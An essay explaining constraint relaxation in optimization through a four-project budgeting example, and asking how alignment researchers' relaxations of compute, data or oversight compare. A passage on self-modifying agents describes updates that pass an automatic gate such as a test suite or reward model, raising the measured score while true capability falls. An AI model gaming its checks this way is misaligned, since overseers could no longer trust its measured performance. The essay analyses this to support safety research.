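# Constraint Relaxation in Operations Research and What It Teaches About Relaxing Alignment Problems

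## What it means to relax a problem

Constraint relaxation is a technique from mathematical optimization in which an analyst replaces a hard problem with an easier one that has fewer or weaker constraints. The analyst solves the easier problem exactly and uses the answer to learn something about the original. The technique is central to operations research, which developed around tasks such as routing trucks, scheduling crews and dividing budgets, where there are too many possible plans to examine one by one. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, also speak of relaxing a problem. They assume unlimited computing power, unlimited data or a perfect judge supervising the system, and see what remains of the problem. Whether the two practices are similar in substance depends on what relaxation provides in optimization and under what conditions.

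### Optimization problems

An optimization problem has variables, whose values we choose; an objective, the number we want to make as large or as small as possible; and constraints, the conditions a choice must meet. A choice that meets every constraint is *feasible*, and the feasible choice with the best objective value is the *optimum*. In optimization, "solution" means any choice of values, so a solution can be infeasible.

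Fisher (1985), in *An Applications Oriented Guide to Lagrangian Relaxation*, works through an example small enough to check by hand. Fisher gives it in algebra, but it is easy to read as a budgeting problem with four projects and a budget of 10.

| Project | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

At most one of A and B may go ahead, and at most one of C and D. Each project is all or nothing, so there are nine combinations, and only A with D exceeds the budget. The best of the other eight is A alone, with a value of 16. Adding C would fit the budget but would not raise the value. With four projects, it is easy to check every combination, but four hundred yes-or-no decisions can have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe, which is too many to check.

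### The two conditions

If the analyst ignores the budget, the best plan is A with D, worth 20. If the analyst instead keeps the budget but can fund a fraction of a project, the result is the *LP relaxation*, the linear program obtained by letting whole-number variables take fractional values. (A linear program has only continuous variables and straight-line relationships, and computers solve even very large ones quickly.) Its best plan funds all of A and half of D, spends exactly 10, and is worth 18.

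Both are relaxations in the strict sense. Ralphs, in *Computational Integer Programming*, a set of lecture notes, defines the term by two conditions. Write S for the feasible set of the original problem and c(x) for the score of a solution x, with higher scores better. Write T for the feasible set of the new problem and f(x) for its scoring rule. The new problem is a relaxation if

1. every x in S is also in T, so that no original solution is lost;
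2. f(x) ≥ c(x) for every x in S, so that no original solution scores worse than before.

For problems of minimizing a cost, Bricker (2000), in *Relaxations*, gives the same pair with the inequality turned round.

Dropping the budget leaves the scoring rule unchanged, but some relaxations also change the scoring rule, or objective. Lagrangian relaxation, for example, removes a constraint and adds a penalty to the objective for violating it. Such a change is harmless as long as no solution allowed in the original problem scores lower than it did before.

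From the two conditions it follows that the relaxed optimum is a *bound*, a value that the original optimum provably cannot beat. Let x* be the best solution of the original problem. It is still available in the relaxed problem, where it scores at least as much as before, and the relaxed optimum is at least as good as anything available there:

c(x*) ≤ f(x*) ≤ the maximum of f over T.

So once the LP relaxation gives 18, the analyst knows that no selection of whole projects can reach 19, even without knowing x*. This is what makes the method attractive.

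Ralphs and Bricker both list two further results. If the relaxed problem has no feasible solution, neither does the original, because any solution to the original would also be feasible in the relaxed problem. And if the relaxed optimum is feasible in the original and has the same value there, it is also the original optimum. Ralphs adds that the analyst must solve the relaxed problem to optimality. Someone who ignores the budget but stops searching at B with D has a value of 14, which is below the true optimum of 16 and so is not an upper bound.

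A relaxation guarantees only a bound, so a bound of 18 does not mean that the original problem can attain 18. Similarly, Molzahn and Hiskens (2019) point out in *A Survey of Relaxations and Approximations of the Power Flow Equations* that if the relaxation is infeasible, the original problem is too, but if the relaxation is feasible, the original may or may not be.

### Restrictions, approximations and toy models

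There are other ways to make a problem easier, and people often call them relaxations too.

A *restriction* does the opposite of a relaxation by adding constraints, so that only some of the original solutions remain. If the manager of the four projects has promised that D will go ahead, the best remaining plan is B with D, worth 14. That plan is within budget but worth 2 less than the best one. Engineers use restrictions deliberately. *A Review of Recent Developments in Nonlinear Optimization of Electric Power Systems* (Molzahn, 2020) describes methods that find a simple region lying wholly inside the safe operating range of a power grid, so that any point in the region is safe to use. In a maximization problem, a restriction gives a usable solution whose value is a lower bound on the optimum, while a relaxation gives an upper bound. Here the optimum must lie between 14 and 18.

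*Elements of Large-Scale Mathematical Programming Part I* (Geoffrion, 1970) presents relaxation and restriction as complementary strategies for large problems. In relaxation, the analyst solves the problem without some of its constraints, adds back any that the solution violates, and solves again. A solution that violates none of them is optimal. In restriction, the analyst starts with extra constraints and releases them as long as doing so improves the result. If time runs out, restriction has produced a usable plan at every round, while relaxation has produced only a series of tighter bounds.

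An *approximation* replaces some part of the problem with something close to it. Grid operators commonly use a simplified model of alternating current that leaves out voltage magnitudes and reactive power (the share of the power that surges back and forth without doing useful work). Molzahn and Hiskens observe that such models can be quite accurate under typical conditions but, unlike relaxations, can't guarantee a bound on the optimum or certify that a problem is infeasible. In the budget example, an estimator who puts the cost of A at 11 instead of 8 will conclude that A is unaffordable and that the best plan is worth 14, which is too low. If the estimator had only underestimated costs, every affordable plan would have stayed affordable, and the rough version would have been a relaxation. An approximation can therefore be much more accurate than a relaxation and still give no bound on the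 optimum, unless we know the direction of its errors.

A toy model is a small problem with its own variables and numbers, such as a budget with two invented projects. It may teach a student a good deal about budgeting, but its lessons carry over to the four-project problem only by analogy. It does not contain the solutions of that problem, so neither condition for a relaxation can be applied, and its optimum has no fixed relation to 16.

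### What a relaxed answer is good for

Optimizers use the answer to a relaxed problem as a bound, as guidance, and as a starting point for a feasible solution.

Ralphs calls the bound the main purpose of a relaxation. The bound is usually used in branch and bound, a method that splits a problem into cases and discards any case whose bound is no better than a solution already found. Suppose the analyst has found A alone, worth 16, and wants to know whether anything beats it. If A is rejected, the LP relaxation gives at most 14, so the analyst can discard that case. If both A and D are accepted, the cost is at least 12 and the relaxation is infeasible. The only remaining case is A without D, worth 16. This proves that 16 is the optimum without listing every combination, which avoids much computation on large problems.

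Using a relaxation for guidance is less rigorous. The relaxed answer shows where the difficulty lies. In the LP relaxation, the budget is fully spent and project D is half funded, so both deserve attention. Molzahn and Hiskens mention that constraints binding in a relaxed solution can help set up a more exact search. People also relax problems for guidance without any mathematics. *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory*, an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives the example of a trip home for the holidays. The traveler books the flight first and ignores how to reach the airport, because any of several ways will do. The method fails if the traveler misjudges which constraint is easy and, for example, goes to the airport on December 22 hoping to buy a seat. No theorem protects against that mistake, so the guidance is only as good as the judgment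 that the ignored constraint will be easy to satisfy later.

The solution to a relaxed problem can also be a starting point for a feasible solution to the original. Fisher reports that the solution of a Lagrangian relaxation is rarely feasible in the original problem, but is often close enough that minor changes can make it so. He thought such repairs might prove as important in practice as the bounds. In the budget example, half of project D is useless, so the repair is to drop it. That leaves project A alone, which happens to be optimal, though a repaired solution won't always be.

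How well relaxation works depends on how closely the relaxed problem resembles the original. Hooker (2012), in *Relaxation*, describes the ideal relaxation as both easy to solve and tight, meaning close to the original, because the answer to a tight relaxation is more likely to be feasible or, if not, to give a good bound. Tighter relaxations are usually harder to solve, while ignoring every constraint makes the problem very easy but the answer nearly useless.

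### Relaxing the alignment problem

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a common definition of alignment: making sure that an AI's goals, values and behaviors are consistent with what its creators or operators intend. It also notes that the literature contains many definitions, some of them incompatible, and that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values, if any, current systems have. Much research therefore has a simpler aim, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." Developers pursue that aim under limits. Computing power costs money. The limited data about what people want covers only some of the situations a system will meet. The overseer, the person or system that judges an AI's behavior in order to train or correct it, makes mistakes and cannot check everything.

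In *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, Alex Turner (2020), then a doctoral student working on alignment, imagines a newcomer who tries to meet every requirement at once. The training objective must be right, and the trained system must actually pursue it. The system must also compete with systems built without such care and not take much longer to train, and its developers must know in advance that it will work. The newcomer gives up, which doesn't surprise Turner, because the problem in that form is "wildly overconstrained." He urges his colleagues to drop or weaken constraints, making many simplifying assumptions, until the problem is still a little confusing but allows some progress.

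Turner says that all his favorite research ideas came about this way, including a measure of an AI's impact on the world. This is one researcher's account of his successes, so we can't tell from it how often the same tactic failed. He also concedes that the discouraged newcomer is a guess and that he hasn't surveyed any. His account of how people get unstuck is quite believable, but it is no evidence that the answer to a relaxed alignment problem bears any fixed relation to the answer to the real one.

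Turner's second success story shows how loosely he uses the word "relax". He wanted to explain instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as money or power. He stopped trying to explain it for arbitrary environments and studied small artificial worlds in which each action has only one possible outcome. This is a special case rather than a relaxation, though it resembles a relaxation in one way. A theory meant to hold everywhere must also hold in the small worlds, so a failure there would refute it. But success there doesn't show that the theory holds in larger worlds, and even a failure wouldn't refute it if the artificial world fell outside the range the theory was meant to cover.

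Turner gives two warnings. The first is not to assume away all of the difficulty. Fisher similarly wants a relaxation that makes the problem significantly easier, "but not too easy." The second is that relaxation works badly on a problem that is not well posed. Turner's example is free will, which nobody could usefully relax because nobody agrees on what would count as solving it. In optimization terms, the problem has no feasible set, so there is no way to check that the easier problem's feasible set contains it. This warning could fairly apply to alignment itself, given the incompatible definitions that the Singapore document reports. Optimizers start with a written objective and a written list of constraints, whereas alignment researchers have the phrase "as intended," and much of their research tries to define it.

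In a comment on his post *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2020) argues that any solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one, so the relaxed problem can never be harder. This is the requirement that a relaxation keep every original solution, and it needs only some agreement about what passes and what fails, not a scoring rule. Wentworth concludes that if a problem resists every attempt even with unlimited data and computing power, it is a good candidate for a hard problem. It is only a candidate because researchers who fail to solve a relaxed alignment problem may not have thought of the solution yet, whereas an optimizer that finds a relaxation infeasible has proved that no solution exists.

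A reader of Turner's post added that the skill lies in moving back and forth between asking whether one could solve a problem given some assumption and asking whether one can make that assumption. Turner's stories support the claim that a relaxed problem can provide guidance, at least in his own case. For a relaxed solution to serve as a starting point, there would have to be a way to restore the missing constraint without making the solution too much worse. For it to serve as a bound, the relaxation would have to meet both of the optimizer's conditions and be solved exactly. Which of these three uses can alignment researchers claim when they assume away limits on compute, data or oversight?

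## Choosing which constraint to relax

The four-project problem has a budget and two exclusions, and an analyst can relax any of them. The choice affects how good the bound will be. With x₁ to x₄ standing for projects A to D, Fisher writes the problem as

maximize 16x₁ + 10x₂ + 4x₄, subject to

- 8x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 4x₄ ≤ 10 (the budget)
- x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 (at most one of A and B)
- x₃ + x₄ ≤ 1 (at most one of C and D)

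where every variable is 0 or 1. The numbers to keep in mind are the optimum of 16 and the LP bound of 18.

### Putting a price on the budget

Dropping the budget outright gave a bound of 20. *Lagrangian relaxation* is less drastic. The analyst removes the budget constraint but charges a price u, the *multiplier*, for every unit of overspending, and credits the same price for every unit left unspent. The objective becomes

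16x₁ + 10x₂ + 4x₄ + u(10 − 8x₁ − 2x₂ − x₃ − 4x₄).

As long as u is not negative, this is a relaxation in the strict sense. Every plan within the budget is still allowed and scores at least its old value, because the added term is zero or positive for such a plan. So the best score is at least 16 for any such u.

The new problem is also very easy. At price u, project A is worth 16 − 8u, B is worth 10 − 2u, and so on. The analyst takes the better project of each pair, or neither if both are worth less than nothing, and adds 10u. Fisher tries seven prices:

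| Price u | Best plan | Cost of plan | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A and D | 12 | 20 |
| 1/2 | A and D | 12 | 19 |
| 3/4 | A and D | 12 | 18.5 |
| 1 | A; B; A and D; or B and D (tied) | 8, 2, 12 or 6 | 18 |
| 2 | B | 2 | 26 |
| 3 | B | 2 | 34 |
| 6 | nothing | 0 | 60 |

When the price is too low, the best plan overspends, and when it is too high, the plan leaves most of the money unused. Fisher notes that a price that made spending exactly match the budget would give a tight bound, but such a price need not exist. None exists here, because no combination that respects the two exclusions costs exactly 10.

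No value of the multiplier u gives a bound below 18. The plan "A and D" scores 20 − 2u, the plan "B alone" scores 10 + 8u, and the bound is at least as large as both. Both scores equal 18 at u = 1. The first is above 18 when u is smaller, and the second is above 18 when u is larger.

Project A alone is one of the tied plans at that price and fits the budget, but this does not prove it optimal. Gaudioso's *A view of Lagrangian relaxation and its applications* shows that, under an "at most" constraint, such a plan is within price × unused amount of the optimum. Project A leaves 2 units unspent at a price of 1, so the analyst knows only that no plan within the budget beats it by more than 2.

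### Finding the price

With one constraint an analyst can find the price by trial and error. With thousands, the usual tool is the *subgradient method*, which repeatedly solves the priced problem and moves each price according to how far the answer misses the constraint. For the budget the rule is

new u = max{0, u − t × (10 − cost of the current plan)},

where t is the step size. Overspending raises the price and underspending lowers it. Fisher starts from u = 0 and compares three schedules of step sizes:

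| Step sizes | Successive prices | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | Never settles |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 0, 2, 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, … | Approaches 1, the best price |
| 1, 1/3, 1/9, 1/27, … | 0, 2, 0, 0.222, 0.296, 0.321, 0.329, 0.332, … | Approaches 1/3 |

In the last schedule the steps shrink too fast. After the price falls back to 0, the remaining moves add up to only 1/3, so the price levels off at 1/3 and the bound at about 19.3, which is valid but worse than necessary. Held, Wolfe and Crowder proved in 1974 that the method reaches the best bound if the steps shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit, as with steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The halving schedule doesn't meet this condition, since its steps sum to 2, but it succeeds here because the remaining moves happen to add up to exactly 1.

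To set the step size, Fisher recommends subtracting the best feasible value found so far from the current bound, dividing by the sum of the squared misses, and multiplying by a factor between 0 and 2. The method has no natural stopping point unless the bound equals a feasible value, so analysts usually limit the number of rounds.

### Pricing the exclusions instead

Suppose the analyst keeps the budget constraint and replaces the two exclusions with penalties in the objective. The relaxed problem is then a *knapsack problem*, which asks for the most valuable set of projects that fits within a budget of 10.

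With both prices at 0, the best affordable set is A with B, worth 26. It breaks the A–B exclusion by 1 and falls 1 short of the C–D limit. Fisher's formula, with the factor set to 1, gives a step of 26 ÷ 2 = 13, so the A–B price rises to 13 while the C–D price, which cannot go below zero, stays at 0. Now the best choice is D alone, which is feasible and worth 4, and the bound drops to 17. The next step returns the A–B price to 0 and the bound to 26, since the method does not guarantee improvement at every round. The following step is (26 − 4) ÷ 2 = 11. At an A–B price of 11, the best plan is A alone and the bound is 16. A alone satisfies both exclusions and is worth 16, which matches the bound and proves it optimal.

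Geoffrion's theorem explains why Lagrangian relaxation of the exclusions closes the gap when relaxing the budget cannot. Fisher cites Geoffrion's 1974 result that the best Lagrangian bound is never worse than the LP bound. Dey, Meunier and Morán R. (2025), in *Geoffrion’s Theorem Beyond Finiteness and Rationality*, state the fuller version, which explains when it is better. The *convex hull* is the set of all weighted averages of the whole-number plans that satisfy the constraints the analyst kept. The best Lagrangian bound equals the highest value of any average in this set that also satisfies the relaxed constraints in their original form.

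If the analyst keeps the exclusions, "A and D" and "A alone" are both allowed. Averaging the two equally gives the LP solution again: all of A and half of D, which costs exactly 10 and is worth 18. If the analyst keeps the budget, no mixture of affordable plans gives that average, because every plan in the mixture would have to include A, and no affordable plan includes both A and D.

The general test is whether the Lagrangian subproblem would have whole-number answers even if fractions were allowed. If so, the Lagrangian bound can at best equal the LP bound, and Gaudioso remarks that this happens rather often. Analysts may still prefer the Lagrangian method then, because the linear program can be enormous and whole-number answers are often easier to repair.

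Dey and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes either finitely many plans or whole-number points in a region with rational boundaries, and they construct cases where it fails. In one, the task is to maximize x, where x and y are non-negative whole numbers and the constraints y ≤ √2·x and y ≥ √2·x force y = √2·x. Since √2 is irrational, only x = y = 0 works, so the optimum is 0. If the second constraint is replaced with a penalty of λ per unit of violation, then for every x some whole number y is at most 1 below √2·x. The penalty therefore need never exceed λ, while x can grow without limit. The resulting bound is infinite for every λ, although the theorem's formula would give 0. An infinite bound is valid but useless. This cannot happen in budgeting problems with finitely many plans.

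### Easier, but not too easy

The table compares the options for the four-project problem. The prices in its lower half are the best available.

| Relaxation | Task that remains | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Drop all three constraints | Fund everything of value | 30 |
| Drop the exclusions | Pack the budget | 26 |
| Drop the budget | Pick the better of each pair | 20 |
| Price all three constraints | Judge each project alone | 18 |
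| Price the budget | Pick the better of each pair | 18 |
| Price the exclusions | Pack the budget | 16 |

This illustrates Fisher's advice that a relaxation should make the problem significantly easier, but not too easy. Judging each project alone takes no effort, but the bound is no better than the LP bound. Choosing the best set of projects within a budget is hard in the worst case, but standard methods such as dynamic programming solve it well in practice, and here the extra work gives an exact answer.

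The better constraint to relax depends on whether the analyst drops it outright or penalizes violations of it. Dropping the budget does less damage than dropping the exclusions (20 against 26), but with good multipliers the order is reversed. An analyst who compared only the outright omissions would therefore have relaxed the wrong constraint.

According to Fisher's *The Lagrangian Relaxation Method for Solving Integer Programming Problems* (1981), one of the most computationally useful ideas of the 1970s was that many hard problems are easy problems with a fairly small number of side constraints. To find the easy problem, analysts can start from the full list of constraints and try removing different ones, or start from a familiar model, such as the shortest route through a network, and add what it lacks. Fisher calls the choice "to some extent an art", but analysts typically check it by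 building several relaxations and comparing their bounds, both by experiment and with Geoffrion's theorem.

Alignment researchers mostly drop constraints, although some developers penalize violations of safety constraints when they train language models. Researchers also lack bounds for comparing one relaxation with another. Without that check, a researcher can assume away the whole difficulty, or seem to simplify a problem while leaving it just as hard. The theory of self-modifying agents has an example of each mistake.

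### An agent that simulates its successor

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider an AI agent that can rewrite its own code or build a successor. Their paper, *Embedded Agency*, surveys the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on. The agent decides exactly what to build, but how can it be sure that a successor much more intelligent than itself will pursue the same goals?

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, adds that the agent must approve the successor's design without knowing its exact future actions. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could not foresee the chess computer's moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they could justifiably conclude that it would try to win.

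A researcher looking for an easier problem might give the agent unlimited computing power, so that it can simulate each possible successor exactly and approve a design if its consequences are good. This solves the relaxed problem but teaches almost nothing, because the original question was how to trust a system whose actions one cannot predict.

The assumption also adds a constraint. To simulate a successor in full, the agent must be larger than the successor, so it can approve only successors weaker than itself, which excludes the ones the problem was about. In operations research terms, the new problem is neither a relaxation nor a restriction of the original, because the researcher has relaxed one constraint and added another.

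In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on simulation. They consider an automatic gate, such as a test suite or a reward model, that must accept or reject each proposed update to an agent. In general, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong.

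If the designers cap both the running time of each candidate and the number of candidates, the gate can run them all. An update that ran the whole gate inside itself would exceed the time limit, so the trick no longer works and the guarantee returns. But the guarantee covers only performance within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the score measured within the limit rises at every round while true performance falls. For example, an agent might start out able to solve all ten tasks in a set, but too slowly for any to count, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the agent fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, and the number of tasks the agent can do has fallen from 10 to 5. The construction shows that exact simulation up to a limit leaves open what happens beyond it, but it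 isn't evidence of how often such drift occurs.

A better relaxation keeps unlimited computing power but forbids exact simulation. The agent must reason about its successor in general terms, say by searching without limit for logical proofs that whatever the successor does will be acceptable. This is still far from any real system, but it leaves a difficulty that Demski and Garrabrant call the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem in logic. The theorem is that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true," it can also prove P. An agent that trusted every proof its equally powerful successor might produce would have to accept that statement for every P, and so could prove anything, including falsehoods. This relaxed problem is easier than the real one without being too easy, at least for agents that reason by proof. The obstacle might be peculiar to logic, which someone could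 test by trying to show how an agent reasoning with probabilities avoids it.

### A symbol in place of the difficulty

The other failure concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI has unlimited computing power, considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to someone playing a video game. The player presses buttons and watches the screen, and nothing in the game can alter the player's brain.

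A real agent runs on hardware that its own actions can damage. A researcher who wants to allow for this might write the value of an action as

(expected reward, calculated as in AIXI) + R,

where R stands for the expected value of everything the action does to the agent's own machinery. The formula looks complete, but there is no rule for calculating R. Before, AIXI had an exact definition, and one could write the program if not run it. With R in the formula, nobody can write the program.

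This resembles Lagrangian relaxation, which also removes a difficult constraint and adds a term to the objective. But the Lagrangian term, u(10 − cost), has a definite value for every plan, so the analyst can solve the new problem and prove that its answer is a bound. Nobody can do either with R, which only names the constraint and leaves it as hard as before.

Progress here means replacing R with something definite enough to fail. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions with the same universal model it uses for everything else, instead of treating them as coming from outside. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this model can fail even when the reward just repeats the agent's last action, because for some sequences of actions it never learns the pattern. Rescaling the probabilities so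 that they sum to one restores learning in deterministic environments. The bad sequences are worst cases, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose one. Even so, their work provides a theorem and an open question, and R provided neither.

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) chooses his relaxation more explicitly. He keeps computing power unlimited and asks only about the difficulties that remain. An agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a calculator or a notepad, so he concludes that AIXI can't teach us much about thinking with limited resources. But such an agent can still be damaged. His example is a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions and assumes it will carry them out, so it would keep going back in, each time intending to behave properly.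 Wyeth's agent plans one step at a time and learns to predict its later actions, so it can take such corruption into account.

That ability can also lead to worse choices. An agent that doubts its future actions may refuse to swim to a better island because it fears it will choose to sink once in the water. Wyeth offered a theorem on when enough self-trust would make the agent's behavior nearly optimal, then marked it as broken after finding an error in the proof. He also worries that the relaxed problem may not be well defined. Any agent inside a universe with limited computation is also limited, and the answer may depend on how one imagines removing those limits.

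### Choosing without bounds

In optimization, a constraint's shadow price measures how much the constraint matters. The budget's shadow price of 1 means that one more unit of money would raise the LP optimum from 18 to 19. The C–D exclusion has a shadow price of 0 at the best bound, and the analyst could delete it without changing the optimum of 16. Alignment researchers need another way to judge which constraint to relax.

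In *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory*, Wentworth suggests using failed attempts to estimate how much each constraint limits the possible solutions. He calls a constraint "taut" if it blocks many different solutions and "slack" if there are many easy ways to meet it. For example, someone trying to put an object into orbit without a big rocket might consider a weather balloon, a giant gun, a very tall tower, or a long spinning tether. The balloon and the tower can both lift the object very high, but it would fall back down because staying in orbit also takes an enormous sideways speed. Height is therefore slack and can be ignored for now, while speed is taut and must stay in the problem.

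*Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* applies this to alignment, arguing that watching bad ideas fail is valuable mostly because it reveals the taut constraints. It criticizes researchers for more often relaxing those constraints, most commonly by planning to hand the hard parts to a future AI. But the method depends on which ideas people try. If they all think alike, a constraint may look taut only because nobody has thought of the easy way around it.

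MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes in the opposite direction in *MIRI's Approach*. It makes the challenge far simpler and looks for what it still cannot solve. Its example is a computer the size of Jupiter with a single goal, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. With that much computing power, we know in principle how to find models that predict the machine's observations. But those models are black boxes, and the program would have to look inside them and count the carbon atoms, even after it discovered that atoms are made of smaller particles. MIRI did not know how to write such a program. The simplification removes the difficulties of human values and limited computing power, and leaves a problem that researchers can state precisely. MIRI then keeps only problems that researchers can work on now, that ordinary AI research is unlikely to solve, and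 that would be unsafe to leave to a machine.

Asking for a program, even one that no physical computer could run, also exposes a residual term, because the programmer gets stuck at R. It would not expose the exact-simulation failure, because that program is easy to write. In that case the ease is the warning sign, and the remedy is to state exactly what the assumption made trivial and add it back as a requirement. johnswentworth offers a check against the reverse mistake: a solution need not use the extra computing power, so if removing the limit seems to make a problem harder, the researcher has made an error.

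These tests don't give a numerical way to choose between relaxations, but a researcher can still try several on the same problem, as Fisher did. If trusting a successor remains difficult when we assume unlimited computing power, and also when we instead assume a much simpler goal, then neither assumption removed the main difficulty. If the difficulty disappears under only one assumption, as it does under exact simulation, that assumption is the one to examine.

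## Checking that the relaxed problem gives a bound

Dropping the budget from the four-project problem automatically gives a relaxation, because every plan that was allowed before is still allowed and project A is still worth 16. In many problems, though, somebody else responds to the plan, as drivers do when a city closes a road. If the dropped constraint limited that response, the same plan can lead to a different result in the new problem, so the new optimum may not bound the old one.

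Alignment problems often have this structure, because a developer chooses a design and the AI system then acts. A researcher who drops a limit on computing power therefore needs to know whether that limit applied to the developer or to the AI system.

### More options for the designer, the adversary or both

The simplest second decision-maker is an adversary, who wants the exact opposite of what the designer wants. The designer picks a design x from a set X. The adversary sees it and picks an attack y from a set Y, and the designer suffers a loss L(x, y). The designer's best guaranteed result is

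V(X, Y) = the minimum over x in X of the maximum over y in Y of L(x, y).

Someone can loosen this problem in three ways.

1. **The designer gets more options.** X grows to X′. Every old design is still available and has the same worst-case loss, and the minimum over a larger set can't be higher. So V(X′, Y) ≤ V(X, Y), and the new value is an optimistic bound.
2. **The adversary gets more options.** Y grows to Y′. The maximum over a larger set can't be lower, so every design's worst-case loss rises or stays the same, and so does the smallest of them. So V(X, Y′) ≥ V(X, Y), and the new value is a pessimistic bound.
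3. **Both get more options.** The two results above give V(X′, Y) ≤ V(X′, Y′) ≤ V(X, Y′). But V(X, Y) lies between the same two limits, so the new value may be above or below the old one.

A small table of losses shows all three. At first there are only the designs P and Q and the attacks a and b.

| | Attack a | Attack b | Attack c (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design P | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Design Q | 7 | 5 | 8 |
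| Design R (new) | 3 | 4 | r |

P is the best design at first, with a worst-case loss of 6. Adding only design R reduces the lowest worst-case loss to 4. Adding only attack c raises it to 8 and makes Q the best design. If both are added, the result depends on r, the loss when attack c is used against design R. With r = 2 the lowest worst-case loss is 4, which is better than the original 6, and with r = 7 it is 7, which is worse.

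Giving the adversary more options restricts the designer's problem, even though it may look like removing constraints, because a design must now hold up against more attacks. This restriction is useful for safety because a design that loses at most 8 against the larger set of attacks also loses at most 8 against the real set. Methods for certifying neural networks deliberately enlarge the set of attacks for this reason.

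### A follower with its own goal

Most second decision-makers pursue their own goals rather than oppose the first. Drivers who avoid a toll road, for example, want a cheap trip and don't care about the toll agency's revenue. In *Linear and Mixed-Integer Bilevel Optimization*, Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt (2026) call the toll agency the leader and the driver the follower. The leader chooses x, and the follower then chooses a y that is best by its own objective. A solution (x, y) is feasible only if y is a best reply to x.

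If a problem has one decision-maker and its variables must be whole numbers, allowing fractions gives the LP relaxation. Beck and colleagues explain that in a two-level problem, letting the leader use fractions still gives a relaxation, but letting the follower use them is not guaranteed to give either a relaxation or a restriction.

In one of their examples, the leader wants x to be as large as possible. The follower wants y to be as large as possible, subject to

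y ≤ 2, 2y ≤ 3 + x, 2x + 6y ≥ 9 and 4x + 2y ≤ 13.

At x = 3, the last two conditions force y to be 1/2. If y must be a whole number, the follower has no permitted reply, so the leader cannot choose x = 3 and the best choice is x = 2. Loosening the follower's constraint to allow fractions makes x = 3 possible, which raises the leader's best value from 2 to 3.

The opposite happens in an example from Moore and Bard (1990), in *The Mixed Integer Linear Bilevel Programming Problem*, the paper that began the study of two-level problems with whole-number variables. The leader wants x + 10y to be as large as possible, and the follower wants y to be as small as possible, subject to

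20y ≤ 30 + 25x, x + 2y ≤ 10, 2x − y ≤ 15 and 2x + 10y ≥ 15.

The table lists the follower's best reply to each x and the leader's resulting score.

| x | Whole-number reply | Leader's score | Fractional reply | Leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | – | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 2 | 21 | 1.3 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | **22** | 1.1 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 13 | 0.9 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 14 | 0.7 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 | 15 | 0.5 | 10 |
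| 6 | 1 | 16 | 0.3 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 | 17 | 0.1 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 18 | 1 | **18** |

When y must be a whole number, the follower has to round it up, which benefits the leader. If the follower can use fractions, its reply to x = 2 drops from 2 to 1.1, and the leader's score drops from 22 to 13. The leader's best score is then 18, at x = 8.

An analyst who took 18 for an upper bound would wrongly conclude that x = 8, y = 1 is optimal, when the true optimum is 22. The solution consists of whole numbers, is feasible in the original problem and has the same value there, which would prove it optimal if this were a true relaxation.

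The error is that the loosened problem excludes a solution to the original. A solution is feasible only if y is no larger than the smallest value the follower can reach. At x = 2, that value is 2 with whole numbers and 1.1 with fractions, so allowing fractions makes x = 2, y = 2 infeasible. Loosening the follower's constraints raises the standard a best reply has to meet. To get a relaxation, Beck and colleagues lower that standard, for example by accepting any reply that is at least as good for the follower as the best one from a smaller set of options.

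In Moore and Bard's example, the follower is in effect an adversary once x is fixed, because it wants y small and the leader wants y large. So it isn't surprising that more freedom for the follower hurts the leader. With other goals, the effect can go either way even when the leader's choice stays the same. Sankaranarayanan and Vatsalya (2024), in *Proximity-based approximation algorithms for integer bilevel programs*, give two tiny examples in which the leader wants y to be small and a heavy penalty keeps x at 0:

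| Follower minimizes | Whole-number reply | Fractional reply | Effect of allowing fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3y − 2)² | 1 | 2/3 | The leader gains |
| (3y − 1)² | 0 | 1/3 | The leader loses |

The follower's preferred point is 2/3 in one example and 1/3 in the other. Rounding raises the follower's reply in the first and lowers it in the second, so removing the need to round has opposite effects on the leader.

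The relaxed problem can still be useful if we know how far the follower's reply can move when the constraint is restored. Sankaranarayanan and Vatsalya study followers that minimize a convex quadratic cost over whole numbers. They analyze the common shortcut of solving the problem as if the follower could choose fractions, keeping the leader's choice, and then working out the follower's real reply. They prove that, when the leader's objective is linear, this shortcut gives the leader a result within a fixed amount of the optimum. That amount depends on the number of variables the follower controls and the shape of its cost function. Nobody has a comparable limit on how much an AI system's behavior can change when it gets more computing power.

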